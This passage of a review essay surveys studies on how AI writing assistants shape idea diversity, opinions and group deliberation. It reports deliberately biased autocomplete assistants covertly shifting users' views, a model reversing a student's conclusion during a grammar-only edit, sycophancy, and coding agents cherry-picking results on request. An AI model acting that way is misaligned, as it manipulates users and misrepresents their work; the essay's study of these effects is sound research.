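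Nguyen and colleagues built their curves by mixing answers from people assigned to work with or without help. In real life, people choose whether to accept help, and those who do may differ from those who don't. In a further experiment, participants could choose, and between 50 and 67 percent accepted. The diversity of participants' hypotheses was close to what the formula gave for those shares. For example, when half of the participants accepted a finished answer to copy, diversity was 84 percent of the unaided level, compared with 83 percent from the formula.

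### Who writes the final text

When the assistant was a single model, diversity generally fell and quality rose as more people used it. Diversity fell fastest when people copied the assistant's draft. It fell less when they edited the draft or had the assistant finish their own, but it still ended below its level without an assistant.

The exception was when people wrote their own answers from the assistant's ideas. When everyone used it this way, stories were slightly less diverse than without help, and hypotheses were more diverse. When the assistant instead wrote up people's ideas, both were less diverse. This may be surprising, since an idea seems to matter more than its wording. It also seems to conflict with Doshi and Hauser's study, in which writers who received ideas produced more similar stories. Perhaps this is because the ideas in Nguyen and colleagues' study were phrases of three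 to five words, which left people a lot to decide.

Li and colleagues found a similar pattern when they passed stories along a chain of planning, writing and two rounds of review and revision. In some chains a different person filled each role, and in others a language model filled them all. The final stories had a diversity of 0.53 in the human chains and 0.19 in the model chains. Putting a person in one role of an otherwise automated chain raised diversity to 0.40 when the person revised, 0.36 when they planned and 0.28 when they wrote the first draft. It was only 0.21 when they reviewed, because the model mostly kept the plot it already had. The model was GPT-4 Turbo, which is now old, so the exact numbers may not hold for newer models. But committee members who only comment on an assistant's draft are all in the reviewing role, which added the least diversity in this study.

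Nguyen and colleagues also replaced the single model with five. For each answer, the assistant used one of them and took on a randomly chosen persona, such as a crime-novel enthusiast from Washington, D.C. The table shows how much this raised diversity when everyone used the assistant, in percentage points of the unaided level.

| What the person did | Hypotheses | Stories |
|---|---|---|
| Copied the assistant's answer | +43.8 | +46.2 |
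| Gave the assistant a draft to finish | +13.8 | +18.4 |
| Gave the assistant ideas to write up | +13.2 | +18.4 |
| Edited the assistant's draft | +4.4 | +13.5 |
| Wrote from the assistant's ideas | −2.0 | +7.6 |

The mixture of personas and models helped more when people contributed little themselves. When people copied, more than half of the gain came from the personas rather than the additional models, so a company could get much of the benefit by giving one model varied instructions. In the sorting exercise, a similar mixture, with ten models, produced 7.2 different hypotheses in a batch of twenty, nearly as many as people did.

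This is impressive for creative work, where an unexpected idea is valuable whatever prompted it. The benefit to a committee is less clear. A persona chosen at random has no experience of the committee's problem, and the differences it introduces may carry no information about the right answer. Those differences could still lead members to consider an option they had overlooked, as a mistaken objection can.

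### Two specialized assistants

A group could also give each writer more than one assistant. Kumar, Vincentius and colleagues (2026), in *Human Thinking under Plural LLM Assistance*, asked people to write an argumentative essay and a creative one in about five minutes each. Some wrote alone, some got short comments from one general assistant (either Claude or ChatGPT), and the rest got short comments from both, each with a different specialty. For the argumentative essay, one assistant raised counterarguments and the other checked logic and evidence.

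A language model then extracted three to five key points from each essay, and the researchers measured how similar these were across writers. The average similarity was 0.735 for people who wrote alone, 0.748 with one assistant and 0.737 with two. Essays improved with either one or two assistants, and the difference in quality between the two conditions wasn't statistically significant. So using two assistants seems to have given writers most of the benefit with hardly any loss of diversity.

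The evidence for using two assistants is weaker than these averages suggest. People with one assistant wrote significantly more similar essays than people who wrote alone (p = 0.033), but the difference between one assistant and two was not significant at the usual threshold (p = 0.065). The experiment changed the number of assistants, the mix of models and their roles all at once, so it can't show which of these mattered. Only 247 of the 419 people recruited produced two usable essays. People with two assistants also felt overwhelmed or confused more often.

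On the other hand, the comparison may understate the harm of sharing an assistant. Each person with one assistant got either Claude or ChatGPT at random, so the group as a whole used two models. If everyone in it had used the same model, their essays might have been more alike.

### When people have a reason to differ

Most participants in these studies had little reason to stand out. In *Incentives Shape How Humans Co-Create with Generative AI*, Jo and Raghavan (2026) had some writers compete for a bonus for the most original entries, and offered others a bonus if their work met a standard of technical quality. In the first of two experiments, 200 people wrote short stories, and in the second, 400 people wrote pitches for a digital camera. Half of the writers in each experiment could use an assistant as they liked.

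Because no measure of diversity is standard, Jo and Raghavan chose eleven in advance, seven of them based on embeddings. People with an assistant wrote more varied camera pitches when they could earn a bonus for originality, according to six of the seven embedding measures. The differences for short stories were mostly in the same direction but weren't statistically significant. Even with the bonus, people with an assistant wrote less varied texts than people who wrote alone.

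The researchers also saved each text every five seconds to see where the variety came from. Most people with an assistant asked it for at least one complete draft. These drafts were very alike, and many of the stories opened with a variation of "I woke up in...". As people edited, their texts became steadily more different from one another. People competing on originality kept less of the assistant's wording. In the short-story experiment, people who kept little of it wrote stories that were about as varied as those by people without an assistant. But they had chosen how much to keep, so they may have been more independent writers from the start.

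People who had used AI tools more tended to keep more of the assistant's text. If the same is true at work, people's writing could become more similar as they get used to their assistants.

The work people write with an assistant is similar partly because of what they are trying to achieve. A committee chair can change that, for instance by asking each member for a point nobody else is likely to raise. But members who prepare late at night have little incentive to improve on the first adequate draft. A bonus for being different can also reward differences that don't matter to the decision, and the original entries in these experiments scored somewhat lower on technical quality.

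### Forty analyses of the same data

Most committee work is very different from creative writing. In *AI Coding Agents in Social Science*, Alizadeh, Gilardi and colleagues (2026) studied a task closer to expert judgment. In an earlier study, 73 teams of researchers had used the same data to test whether immigration reduces public support for social policy, and had chosen very different methods. Alizadeh and colleagues gave the task to two AI agents, Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, and ran each twenty times without human help. They compared the results with those of twenty of the human teams.

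A full analysis involves many choices, such as which countries to include and which statistical model to fit. To compare two statistical models, the researchers divided the number of choices found in both by the number found in at least one. The median was about 0.45 for pairs of human models and for pairs from Claude Code, but 0.70 for pairs from Codex. By this measure, Claude Code's methods were about as varied as people's, while Codex's were much more alike. Both agents' estimates were mostly close to the human ones.

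This is evidence against the idea that everyone who uses the same assistant will get the same analysis. However, the comparison includes pairs of models from the same run, and Claude Code fitted about 53 models per run, compared with about 16 for a human team. An agent that tries many methods in each run can score as highly varied even if every user gets the same assortment. Some choices did vary less between runs than between human teams. For example, a quarter of the human teams included Eastern Europe, but only two of Claude Code's twenty runs and one of Codex's did.

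The agents' conclusions could also differ because users asked for a particular result. When the researchers told Claude Code to select the results that best fit the hypothesis, the share of runs that declared support for it rose from 10 to 90 percent, though the estimates barely changed. Codex's share rose only from 15 to 25 percent. When the researchers instead told the agents to act as a social scientist who believed the hypothesis, neither agent's estimates or conclusions clearly changed. Two colleagues who asked Claude Code to back opposite hunches could therefore bring conflicting reports to a meeting based on nearly the same numbers, and the group would learn nothing about immigration from their disagreement.

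### What members bring to a meeting

The participants in these experiments did not talk to each other, so the results bear on what members bring to a discussion, but a group can still use that well or badly. How much the loss of variety matters depends partly on what the group is trying to do.

If a group needs only one good idea, higher average quality can make up for less variety. Suppose unaided ideas have an average quality of 50 with a standard deviation of 10, and an assistant raises the average to 55 but cuts the standard deviation to 5. If the ideas vary independently, the best of three would score about 58.5 without the assistant and 59.2 with it, while the best of ten would score about 65.4 without it and 62.7 with it. So, as with estimates, the assistant helps the small group and hurts the larger one. This assumes that the group recognizes its best idea, which groups facing a hidden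 profile often fail to do.

The experiments are much less informative about groups that need facts only some members know. Everyone who wrote about the disappearing stars had the same information. On the hiring committee, only one member knows that Candidate A abandoned two projects, and the assistant can't supply that fact to the others. All three members could bring notes in the same bland style and still have this fact in hers, or bring varied notes that leave it out. To find out which is more likely, researchers would have to give each writer different facts and count how many appear in the notes they write with an assistant. None of these experiments did that.

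## Whether people's opinions converge when an assistant helps them write or reason

The writing experiments compared texts, but a text can change while its author's opinion stays the same. Suppose the member of the hiring committee who wants a good teacher writes to her colleagues with an assistant's help. She may come to believe that publications matter more. She may keep her opinion but send a draft that praises both candidates and recommends neither. Or the draft may recommend Candidate B so forcefully that her colleagues mistake a mild preference for a fixed one and never ask about her doubts. The group can lose useful disagreement in what people believe, what they write, or what readers think they believe. Most experiments measure only one of these, and their results don't all agree.

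### Suggestions from a biased assistant

Jakesch and colleagues (2023), in *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, asked 1,506 Americans to write a short post on whether social media is good for society. A third wrote alone. The rest had an assistant that suggested how to continue their sentences. Hidden instructions made it favor social media for half of these people and criticize it for the other half.

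People with the favorable assistant were about twice as likely as people without an assistant to argue that social media is good. The critical assistant had an equally large effect in the other direction. Few people let the assistant write everything for them. On average, they wrote 63 percent of their sentences without accepting any suggestion and took 11.5 percent entirely from the assistant.

In a survey of participants' own opinions afterward, 45 percent of those who had used the favorable assistant said social media was good for society, compared with 35 percent of those who had written alone. The assistants shifted what people wrote by about 0.5 standard deviations but their stated opinions by only about 0.2, so judging by the posts alone would overestimate the change in opinion. The shift in the posts was nearly twice as large among people who finished in under 160 seconds as among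 those who took four to six minutes, so haste accounted for part of it.

*Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users' Attitudes on Societal Issues* (Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and colleagues, 2026) reports two further experiments by some of the same researchers, with 2,582 people. *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics* (Dolan, 2026) describes how they worked. In the first, 1,485 people wrote about standardized testing in education. Some wrote alone, some got suggestions of about 24 words that favored testing, and some read a list of the AI's arguments before they started. On a five-point scale, people who got suggestions ended up nearly half a point closer to the assistant's position than people who wrote alone. The shift appeared even among the roughly 30 percent who accepted none of the suggestions. Reading the list had a weaker effect, so the arguments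 alone can't explain the whole shift.

In the second experiment, 1,097 people gave their opinions, then weeks later wrote about the death penalty, voting rights for felons, genetically modified organisms or fracking. Only people with an assistant changed their opinions, moving toward its position. The researchers warned some participants about the bias before they wrote and told others afterward, but neither warning nor telling them later reduced the shift. Roughly three-quarters of the people with an assistant called its suggestions "reasonable and balanced", according to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*.

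It isn't clear why writing with a biased assistant changes opinions. People may adjust their opinions to fit what they have just written, infer their opinions from it, or find one side's arguments easier to recall. The experiments measured only short-term effects, so the shift may fade.

Opinions can shift by half a point on average whether or not they converge. Suppose four colleagues rate a proposal 1, 2, 3 and 4 on a five-point scale, and an assistant favors it. If everyone moves up by half a point, the colleagues are as far apart as before. If everyone instead moves a fifth of the way toward 5, the ratings become 1.8, 2.6, 3.4 and 4.2. The average has again risen by half a point, but the spread has shrunk by a fifth. In both cases, the assistant has steered the group, and the colleague who was undecided at 3 now leans in favor.

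The researchers deliberately biased these assistants, so the half-point shift is a poor estimate of an ordinary assistant's effect. An ordinary assistant may lean toward one side on some questions, but probably less strongly and consistently, and it may lean toward whatever the user has just typed. The experiments apply most directly to assistants set up to take a side, such as a workplace assistant that a company has instructed to speak well of a planned merger. Mor Naaman of Cornell University, who worked on both studies, calls deliberate bias in such tools "a very plausible scenario" in a statement quoted by Scientific American.

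### Drafts that change the author's position

Ordinary assistants can remove an opinion from a text even if its author still holds it. For *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026) had 100 people write an essay on whether money leads to happiness. Forty-five wrote alone, and 55 could use one of OpenAI's smaller models however they liked. About half of those 55 let the model write much of the essay, and their essays were neutral 68.9 percent more often than those of people who wrote alone. People who used the model only lightly, for example to look things up, wrote essays much like the unaided ones.

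This evidence is weak because only about 27 people relied heavily on the model, and they chose to do so. People without a firm opinion on money and happiness may be the most willing to let a model write the essay.

The researchers avoided this problem in a second test. They took 86 essays that students had written about self-driving cars in 2021, before ChatGPT existed, along with the feedback each student had received from an expert. They gave both to three language models and compared the models' revisions with the students' own. The students made small changes that took their essays in different directions. The models made larger changes, mostly in one direction, which the researchers describe as toward support. One student had concluded that the perks did not outweigh the cons. When the researchers asked Anthropic's Claude Haiku to correct only the grammar, it changed this to say that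 the drawbacks did not outweigh the benefits.

We can't tell from a single example how often models reverse a conclusion. But a committee member who asks for a grammar check has little reason to reread her argument, so she could easily miss such a change.

The same study looked at a real group decision, the selection of papers for ICLR 2026, a leading machine-learning conference. The conference forbids AI-written reviews, but a detection program classified 21 percent of the reviews as AI-generated. The researchers selected about 9,000 papers that each had one review by a person and one by a model. The models' reviews scored papers one point higher on average. They also focused less on whether a paper was clear and important, and more on whether others could reproduce the work or apply it on a large scale.

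Both reviews covered the same paper, so differences between papers can't explain the gap. Differences between reviewers might, since people who break the rule to save time may also be more lenient. But if several reviewers of one paper use a model, the people who make the final decision may never hear the objection that the paper is unimportant.

### More alike and more extreme

*How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions* (Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues, 2026), a much larger study, found that assistants made people's opinions seem stronger rather than more neutral. The main experiment involved 1,501 adults in the United Kingdom. Each received three political propositions from a pool of 100, such as that the country should make COVID-19 vaccination mandatory. For each proposition, they rated their agreement from 0 to 100, listed their reasons and wrote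 a paragraph of at least 100 words. Claude, ChatGPT or DeepSeek then wrote a paragraph based on the rating, the list or the person's paragraph. The researchers asked people to edit the AI's paragraph until it reflected their opinion.

People changed the AI's paragraph only 23 percent of the time, and most changes were small. In 63 percent of cases, they preferred the AI's paragraph to their own. Convenience is unlikely to explain this preference, because they had already written a paragraph themselves. Just over half of those who preferred the AI's version said it expressed their opinion better.

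More than 10,000 other people then read the paragraphs, without knowing that AI had written any of them, and rated the writers on 29 attributes. The main analysis left out cases where the writer had preferred their own paragraph. With AI, writers seemed more confident (by 7.8 points out of 100), more optimistic (9.6) and more extreme in their political opinions (4.5), as well as less angry and more educated. Readers' ratings of different writers also became more alike on 22 of the 29 attributes.

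People can become both more alike and more extreme, partly because most of the 29 attributes, such as clarity, optimism and education, have nothing to do with which side a writer takes. A supporter and an opponent of mandatory vaccination can both come across as optimistic and educated.

Writers can become more alike in how extreme they seem while moving further apart on the issue. The table shows the stance readers infer for each of four invented writers, from 0 (strongly against) to 100 (strongly in favor). Extremity is the distance from 50.

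| Writer | Stance in own words | Extremity | Stance with AI | Extremity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Firm opponent | 10 | 40 | 9 | 41 |
| Mild opponent | 40 | 10 | 32 | 18 |
| Mild supporter | 60 | 10 | 68 | 18 |
| Firm supporter | 90 | 40 | 91 | 41 |

Average extremity rises by 4.5 points, as in the study. The difference in extremity between the firm and mild writers shrinks from 30 points to 23, so the four are more alike by that measure. But the gap between the mild opponent and the mild supporter grows from 20 points to 36.

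The mild writers change most in this example because AI had the largest effect on people whose own writing made the weakest impression. Writers who had seemed among the least confident gained about 18 points in apparent confidence, while those who had seemed among the most confident gained less than three.

Röttger and colleagues' results suggest that when members write with an AI assistant, a committee may see two confident camps where there had been a range from doubt to conviction, rather than a move toward the middle. Members still disagree about the issue, but the group can no longer tell who is unsure, and an unsure member is often the one most worth questioning. Readers' impressions of the writers also matched what the writers said about themselves less closely when AI had helped.

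The two studies' results probably differ because of what people told the assistant. In the political study, the model always received the writer's opinion in some form. In the study on money and happiness, people could ask for an essay without saying what they thought, and a model that hasn't been given its user's opinion may well present both sides. Neither study tested this explanation.

AI changed readers' ratings less when people wrote more themselves. Across the attributes that readers rated from 0 to 100, the average change was 10.5 points when AI had only the writer's numerical rating to work from, 6.0 when the writer asked it to improve a finished paragraph, and 4.8 when the writer asked it to rewrite one. Naaman told Science News that he turns to AI only after he has written down his own thoughts. In this study, that habit would have roughly halved the distortion.

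Warning writers made no clear difference. Most writers disliked the idea that AI might make their political opinions seem more extreme, so the researchers repeated the experiment with 669 new writers and showed some of them a notice about this. Those writers had to acknowledge the notice before they edited the AI's paragraph and again before they chose between the two versions. They did not edit more or choose their own paragraph more often than writers who saw no notice. The researchers later reduced the exaggeration by changing how the assistant selected its drafts, but writers liked those drafts less.

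### Trust and persuasion

Röttger and colleagues also tested whether these impressions affect how readers behave. They gave 802 people 20 pence for each of four paragraphs and let them send any part of it to the paragraph's author. They told readers that they would triple whatever was sent and that the author could return some of it, so sending more was a sign of trust. Readers sent 1.56 pence more when AI had helped write the paragraph. The difference was 0.58 pence when AI had barely changed how the writer came across and 2.49 pence when it had changed this a lot.

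In another experiment, 7,996 people rated their agreement with a proposition before and after reading a paragraph about it. AI-assisted paragraphs shifted readers' agreement 1.41 points further, on a 100-point scale, than paragraphs people had written alone. The difference was 2.87 points when AI had greatly changed the impression the paragraph gave, and there was no clear difference when AI had changed it little.

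Some of the high-distortion group's gain in trust and persuasiveness may come from the advantage of a clear argument over a muddled one, rather than from distortion itself. AI changed the impression most when the writer's own paragraph was weak, so the AI-assisted paragraphs in this group were probably compared with poorer ones.

Under either explanation, committee members who use the assistant gain influence whether or not they are right. This could help a dissenter who argues badly on paper or writes in a second language, since writers who used AI were far more likely to come across as native English speakers. It could also help a majority that already writes well enough to be heard. The effects are small for a single paragraph, and the readers knew nothing else about the writers, whereas colleagues who have worked together for years have better evidence of whom to trust.

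### Milder opinions after questions from an AI

An assistant can also question people about their opinions instead of writing for them. José Ramón Enríquez of Stanford University tested this in two experiments with 5,000 people (*Beyond argumentation*, 2025). In what Enríquez calls Socratic dialogue, the AI asks people to state the arguments for their position. It adds no information of its own, according to the summary in *AI Should Facilitate Democratic Deliberation at Scale* (2026).

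The first experiment compared Socratic dialogue with reflective writing, with an AI that helped people manage their emotions, and with an AI that corrected their grammar. Socratic dialogue moderated extreme positions on gun regulation related to mental health. The second experiment compared Socratic dialogue with grammar correction alone, on abortion, handgun regulation and voter identification. After Socratic dialogue, people with extreme positions moderated them, gave more money across party lines and endorsed fewer extreme comments. The effect was largest for abortion, the issue on which the parties had agreed most at the start. A month later, the evidence for lasting change was mixed, and opinions on other issues had hardly moved.

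Whether milder opinions are an improvement depends on what people gave up. Suppose an official says she is 95 percent sure a program will work, but only 70 percent of the predictions she makes with that confidence come true. She would do better to say 70 percent. But if she had already said 70 and a conversation moved her to 55, the group would lose some of what she knew. On abortion, people disagree about values as well as facts, and a milder position isn't necessarily closer to a right answer.

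According to Enríquez's analysis of the transcripts, people moderated their views because they considered other perspectives more, not because their arguments improved. Someone who has thought about the other side may have more to contribute to a discussion, even if she holds her own position less firmly.

However, the effect was concentrated among people who had been unsure of their opinions, were easily swayed by political leaders and rarely talked with supporters of the other party. Softening loosely held opinions may do society little harm, but in a small group the unsure person may be the only one who knows an important fact. The third member of the hiring committee was never certain that Candidate A had abandoned two projects, and she might be even less likely to mention it after a private conversation that left her seeing more sides. Groups in hidden-profile experiments also searched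 harder for facts when their members arrived backing different candidates. Private moderation therefore seems more useful before a negotiation, where people need to agree on terms, than before a meeting where they need to share what they know.

The question already matters in practice. Enríquez ran the experiments on deliberation.io, a public discussion platform that Washington, D.C., adopted in 2025, according to the Stanford Digital Economy Lab.

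An AI that argues back can moderate opinions too. In *Reducing political polarization through conversations with artificial intelligence*, Hruschka and Appel (2026) had chatbots oppose the most extreme political views of 1,035 people, and those views became less extreme. But people who moderate their positions don't necessarily become more willing to listen. Argyle and colleagues (2025) found that persuasive messages moderated some people's attitudes but had weaker and less consistent effects on how they treated political opponents.

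### Comparing an assistant with a deliberative poll

In these experiments on moderation, researchers set how the AI talked to people. In *DeliberationBench*, Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx (2026) instead tested what happens when people discuss politics with an ordinary model. They also proposed a way to judge whether the resulting changes of opinion are desirable, which is hard when people disagree about which opinions are right.

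Their standard is the deliberative poll, which the political scientist James Fishkin developed in the 1980s. Organizers survey a random sample of citizens, give them balanced briefing materials, have them discuss the issues in small groups and let them question experts who disagree with one another. They then survey everyone again. If talking to a model shifts opinions in the same direction as this process, the researchers regard the model's influence as more likely to be benign. People can accept this test even if they disagree about whether, say, taxes should rise.

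The researchers took 65 proposals on twelve topics from four American deliberative polls held between 2019 and 2023. Six of the topics concerned how chatbots should behave, and the rest included taxes, energy and voting. They assigned each of 4,088 Americans to one of six models, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Grok 4. Three-quarters of the participants discussed one of the topics with their model for about ten minutes, and the others talked about travel.

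About 44 percent of those who discussed politics or chatbot policy said the conversation had changed their views. Across the proposals, average opinion tended to shift in the same direction as it had in the polls. This pattern did not appear among people who had talked about travel, so the effect came from discussing the issue.

As with the biased assistants, an average shift doesn't show whether people came to agree with one another, so the researchers measured the spread of opinions separately. In the polls on US politics, the standard deviation had fallen by 0.13 on a scale from 0 to 10. After conversations with a model, it rose by about 0.1. The rise was statistically significant compared with people's earlier answers, but not compared with the group that talked about travel (p = 0.07), so it is safer to say that opinions didn't converge than that they spread out. The gap between Democrats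 and Republicans had shrunk by 0.31 points in the polls and didn't clearly change after the conversations.

The researchers suggest sycophancy, a model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear, as one explanation, but they did not test it. A simpler explanation is that people who talk to a model alone don't meet others who disagree with them, as people in a deliberative poll do. The result is mildly reassuring for groups that want to preserve disagreement while their members consult an assistant in private, at least after one short conversation.

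Hewitt and colleagues' experiment also shows why researchers can't infer people's opinions from what models write. In *Social media is populist and polarising; AI may be the opposite*, Burn-Murdoch analyzed chatbots' answers to political questions and concluded that all the chatbots nudge people toward moderate positions that experts tend to share. UnHerd (2026) called the methods questionable. Even if the answers are moderate, the opinions of the people in the experiment did not end up closer together.

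In *AI is changing our minds. When is that a good thing?*, Kroner Dale, de Font-Reaulx and Hewitt acknowledge that a model could score well on their benchmark by moving people in the right direction with faulty or one-sided arguments, and they advise developers not to train models to match the polls. A deliberative poll can also be wrong, in which case a better-informed model would score worse for improving on it.

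The six models had similar effects on people's opinions, with no significant differences between them once the researchers allowed for the number of comparisons. The researchers find this encouraging because it suggests that no one company's model has an unusual influence. But it also means that colleagues who use different companies' models may all be nudged the same way, and they would have trouble noticing a shared shift by comparing their opinions with one another.

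## Experiments on groups that talk with an assistant in the conversation

In most of the experiments on assistants described so far, people worked alone. Several recent experiments put an assistant into live group conversations and recorded what the groups decided. These are the most direct tests of the argument's last two premises, that sharing an assistant reduces useful disagreement in a group and that this reduction leads to worse decisions. In most of them, the assistant facilitated the discussion but did not recommend an answer, so they are less informative about assistants that do.

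### Agreement, accuracy and steering

Agreement is how close members' final positions are to one another. Accuracy is how often groups choose the right answer, if there is one. Steering is the difference between what groups decide with an assistant and what they would have decided without it.

Suppose 100 three-person hiring committees each choose between Candidates A and B. Without an assistant, every vote is two to one, and half the committees choose A. If an assistant makes every vote unanimous and half the committees still choose A, it has increased agreement within the committees without changing the overall result. If the votes stay at two to one but 70 committees choose A, it has shifted the overall result toward A without increasing agreement within the committees. This shift makes the committees more accurate if A is the better candidate and less accurate if B is.

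Researchers compare groups that have an assistant with similar groups that don't, because they can't tell for certain from one group's conversation whether the assistant steered it. They don't know what that group would have decided without the assistant.

### When to summarize, nudge or object

The best evidence that an assistant can help comes from Córdova and colleagues, who had 138 groups of three strangers use a text chat to choose among three candidates for a professorship. Each candidate had ten attributes, such as teaching and funding, rated average, good or exceptional. The researchers told everyone that the right candidate was the one with the most exceptional ratings. All three members saw four of the attributes, and each member also saw two that the others did not. The table shows how many exceptional ratings each member could see before the discussion.

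| | Candidate A | Candidate B | Candidate C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Member 1 | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| Member 2 | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| Member 3 | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| Whole group | 4 | 3 | 3 |

Each member starts with a different favorite, and Member 1 happens to be right that A is best. To see this, Member 3 has to hear about A's mentorship and teaching, which only Member 1 knows about. Member 2 has to hear about A's mentorship, teaching, and collaborations, and only Member 3 knows about the collaborations.

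A third of the groups had no facilitator, a third had a shared one that wrote to everyone, and in the rest each member had a private one whose messages nobody else saw. The system checked the chat for new messages every ten seconds. When it found one, OpenAI's GPT-5 scored a summary, a nudge to a quiet member and a devil's advocate message from 0 to 100 for how much each would help at that moment. The score for a nudge, for example, rose when someone had been silent for eight to ten lines or had named no specific attribute. The score for a devil's advocate message rose when members agreed quickly and fell when they were already arguing.

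If the highest score was above 70, GPT-5 wrote a message of fewer than 75 words. If someone had posted in the meantime, the system discarded the message and started again. As devil's advocate, the facilitator named the group's current favorite, picked a rival and gave strong reasons to choose it instead.

The shared facilitator could not see the ratings, but it had two advantages that an ordinary assistant would lack. Its instructions listed which attributes each member had private information about, so it could prompt the right member about each attribute. Its summaries also followed a template that counted the exceptional ratings mentioned so far for each candidate. Because the right candidate was the one with the most exceptional ratings, each summary showed who was ahead so far. Most hiring committees don't have such a rule for turning a list of facts into a decision.

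Without a facilitator, 15 of 46 groups (32.6 percent) voted unanimously for the right candidate, compared with 26 of 46 (56.5 percent) with private facilitators and also 26 with a shared facilitator. Chance would rarely produce a difference this large (p = 0.009 for both kinds of facilitator combined). Groups with a shared facilitator mentioned more of the private information about the right candidate (an average of 2.3 attributes, compared with 1.7 without a facilitator). Groups with private facilitators mentioned 1.9, not significantly more than groups without a facilitator, but they repeated facts everyone already knew only about half as often.

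### Unanimous and wrong

These figures count a group as correct only if all three members voted for the right candidate. A group that voted two to one for A counts as a failure, so a facilitator could raise the score just by getting divided groups to agree. If facilitation caused harmful convergence, more groups would vote unanimously for a wrong candidate. Córdova and colleagues don't report how many groups did, but the number can be calculated from other figures in the paper.

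According to the paper, the odds of a unanimous vote, for any candidate, were 4.11 times as high with private facilitators as with none, and 4.75 times as high with a shared one. The only counts that fit both ratios are 23 unanimous groups of 46 without a facilitator (odds of 1), 37 of 46 with private facilitators (37/9 = 4.11) and 38 of 46 with a shared one (38/8 = 4.75). Subtracting the groups that were right from these counts gives the number that were unanimously wrong.

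| Final vote | No facilitator | Private facilitators | Shared facilitator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unanimous for the right candidate | 15 | 26 | 26 |
| Unanimous for a wrong candidate | 8 | 11 | 12 |
| Divided | 23 | 9 | 8 |

The main change with a facilitator, private or shared, was that far fewer groups ended divided. Each kind added eleven right decisions and three or four unanimously wrong ones, and the increase in wrong decisions is small enough to be due to chance. Unanimous votes were right about as often as before, at 65 percent without a facilitator, 70 percent with private ones and 68 percent with a shared one.

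Whether this is an improvement depends on what a divided committee would do next. If it would decide by majority vote, part of the apparent gain disappears. For example, if half of the divided groups in each condition had a majority for the right candidate, the success rate would be 58 percent without a facilitator and 65 or 66 percent with one, a gain of about 8 percentage points instead of 24. If a divided committee would instead call the candidates' former colleagues, a divided vote could be worth more than a unanimous one that is right two-thirds of the time.

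In some groups, no more than one member had seen enough by the end of the discussion to know that A was best. These groups still voted unanimously for A in 6 of 28 cases without a facilitator, 15 of 33 with private facilitators and 10 of 23 with a shared one. More than half of the correct decisions in the private condition came from groups in which at least two members voted for A without having seen the facts that justified it. Some may have relied on a colleague who said only that A had a lot of exceptional ratings. Deferring to a colleague often led to the right answer in this experiment because one member had favored A from the start, but it would lead to the wrong answer in a group whose most confident member is wrong.

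The payments also encouraged members to go along with the group. Each member earned a $1.50 bonus only if all three voted for the right candidate, so a member who still had doubts was certain to lose the bonus by voting differently from the others. This rule applied in every condition, so it can't explain the whole difference between them, but it may have made members more receptive to a facilitator that helped them agree.

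The experiment also cannot show which intervention helped, and a facilitator that only kept score might have done as well. Nearly everyone with a facilitator received a summary, while 56 percent of members with private facilitators and 76 percent of those with a shared one saw a devil's advocate message.

### More facts but no better decisions

*Bringing Everyone to the Table* (Alsobay, Rothschild and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger experiment with a less encouraging result. In it, 281 groups of five each chose one of three fictional cities to host a sporting event. Some groups had no help, some saw a message before the discussion encouraging them to share everything they knew, some had a sixth participant without special training as facilitator, and some had OpenAI's GPT-4o as facilitator. GPT-4o had instructions to make sure everyone contributed and to keep track of the pros and cons.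 It posted every 90 seconds and whenever someone addressed it.

Each city gained one point for every good fact and lost one for every bad fact. The best city scored 6 and the runner-up scored 2. But each member had only part of the information, and in every member's part the runner-up scored higher than the best city.

Groups with GPT-4o mentioned 2.9 more of the 30 facts than groups without help, although they sent about the same number of messages. The gain seems to have come partly from people who would otherwise have added nothing. Every member contributed at least one new fact in 61 percent of groups with GPT-4o, compared with 39 percent of groups without help. GPT-4o addressed a particular person in 68 percent of its messages, and the human facilitators did so in 25 percent of theirs. Some participants appreciated being addressed individually, while others felt singled out.

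The extra facts did not lead to better decisions. The best city won in 31 percent of the groups without help and 23 percent of those with GPT-4o, a difference that could easily be due to chance. With 70 groups in each condition, the results are compatible with effects from a loss of about 23 percentage points to a gain of about 6, but hard to reconcile with a gain as large as the one Córdova and colleagues found.

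The groups had often heard enough to choose correctly. If they had added up the good and bad facts mentioned, 60 percent of the groups without help and 63 percent of those with GPT-4o would have picked the best city. A group's choice was more strongly related to what it heard about the runner-up, which everyone had favored at the start, than to what it heard about the best city. The facilitator brought out facts, but members still judged them in light of their first impression, as people had in earlier hidden-profile experiments.

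The two experiments differed in several ways that could explain their results. In the hiring task, the members disagreed, and the right candidate had a supporter from the start. Such disagreement also helped groups in Schulz-Hardt's experiment without AI. In Alsobay and colleagues' experiment, all five members of each group began with the same wrong favorite. Their facilitator was not instructed to play devil's advocate, and that instruction might have been more useful there than in a group that already disagreed.

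The hiring groups also had an explicit rule for finding the right answer and could earn a bonus for finding it. The other groups had to decide for themselves how much friendly residents or humid weather should matter, and they earned the same amount whatever they chose.

The two teams also measured success differently. Alsobay and colleagues scored each group on the decision that a majority of its members reported. All five members reported the same decision in 254 of the 281 groups, so a facilitator could improve the results very little by uniting divided groups. In the hiring experiment, half of the groups without a facilitator ended divided, which left much more room for improvement. A fair comparison would use the same task and vary only whether members began with a common favorite, and neither team did that.

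### Dividing a donation

Many group decisions have no right answer, so the only outcomes to measure are agreement and steering. In *Real-Time Group Dynamics with LLM Facilitation* (Parisi, Thain and colleagues, 2026), groups of three discussed how to divide real donations, $7,200 in total, among charities. The two studies had 879 participants in total. Each group completed three rounds, each with a different set of three charities. In each round, members wrote down their preferred split, talked for five minutes and then each gave a final split.

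The second study is more informative because it included discussions without an assistant. Each of its 225 groups had one round with no facilitator, one with a facilitator that summarized, and one with a facilitator that stepped in when it detected a problem such as uneven participation or premature consensus. Both facilitators used Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash and had instructions not to introduce their own ideas.

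Neither facilitator significantly changed how far groups moved toward agreement. Without a facilitator, average agreement on a scale from 0 to 100 rose from 88.7 before the discussion to 95.9 afterward, and at least half of the discussions ended at 100. This left a facilitator almost no room to raise agreement further. The researchers had also told participants that groups with more agreement would have more influence on where the money went. This gave participants who cared about a charity a reason to compromise on their preferred split so that their group's decision would count for more.

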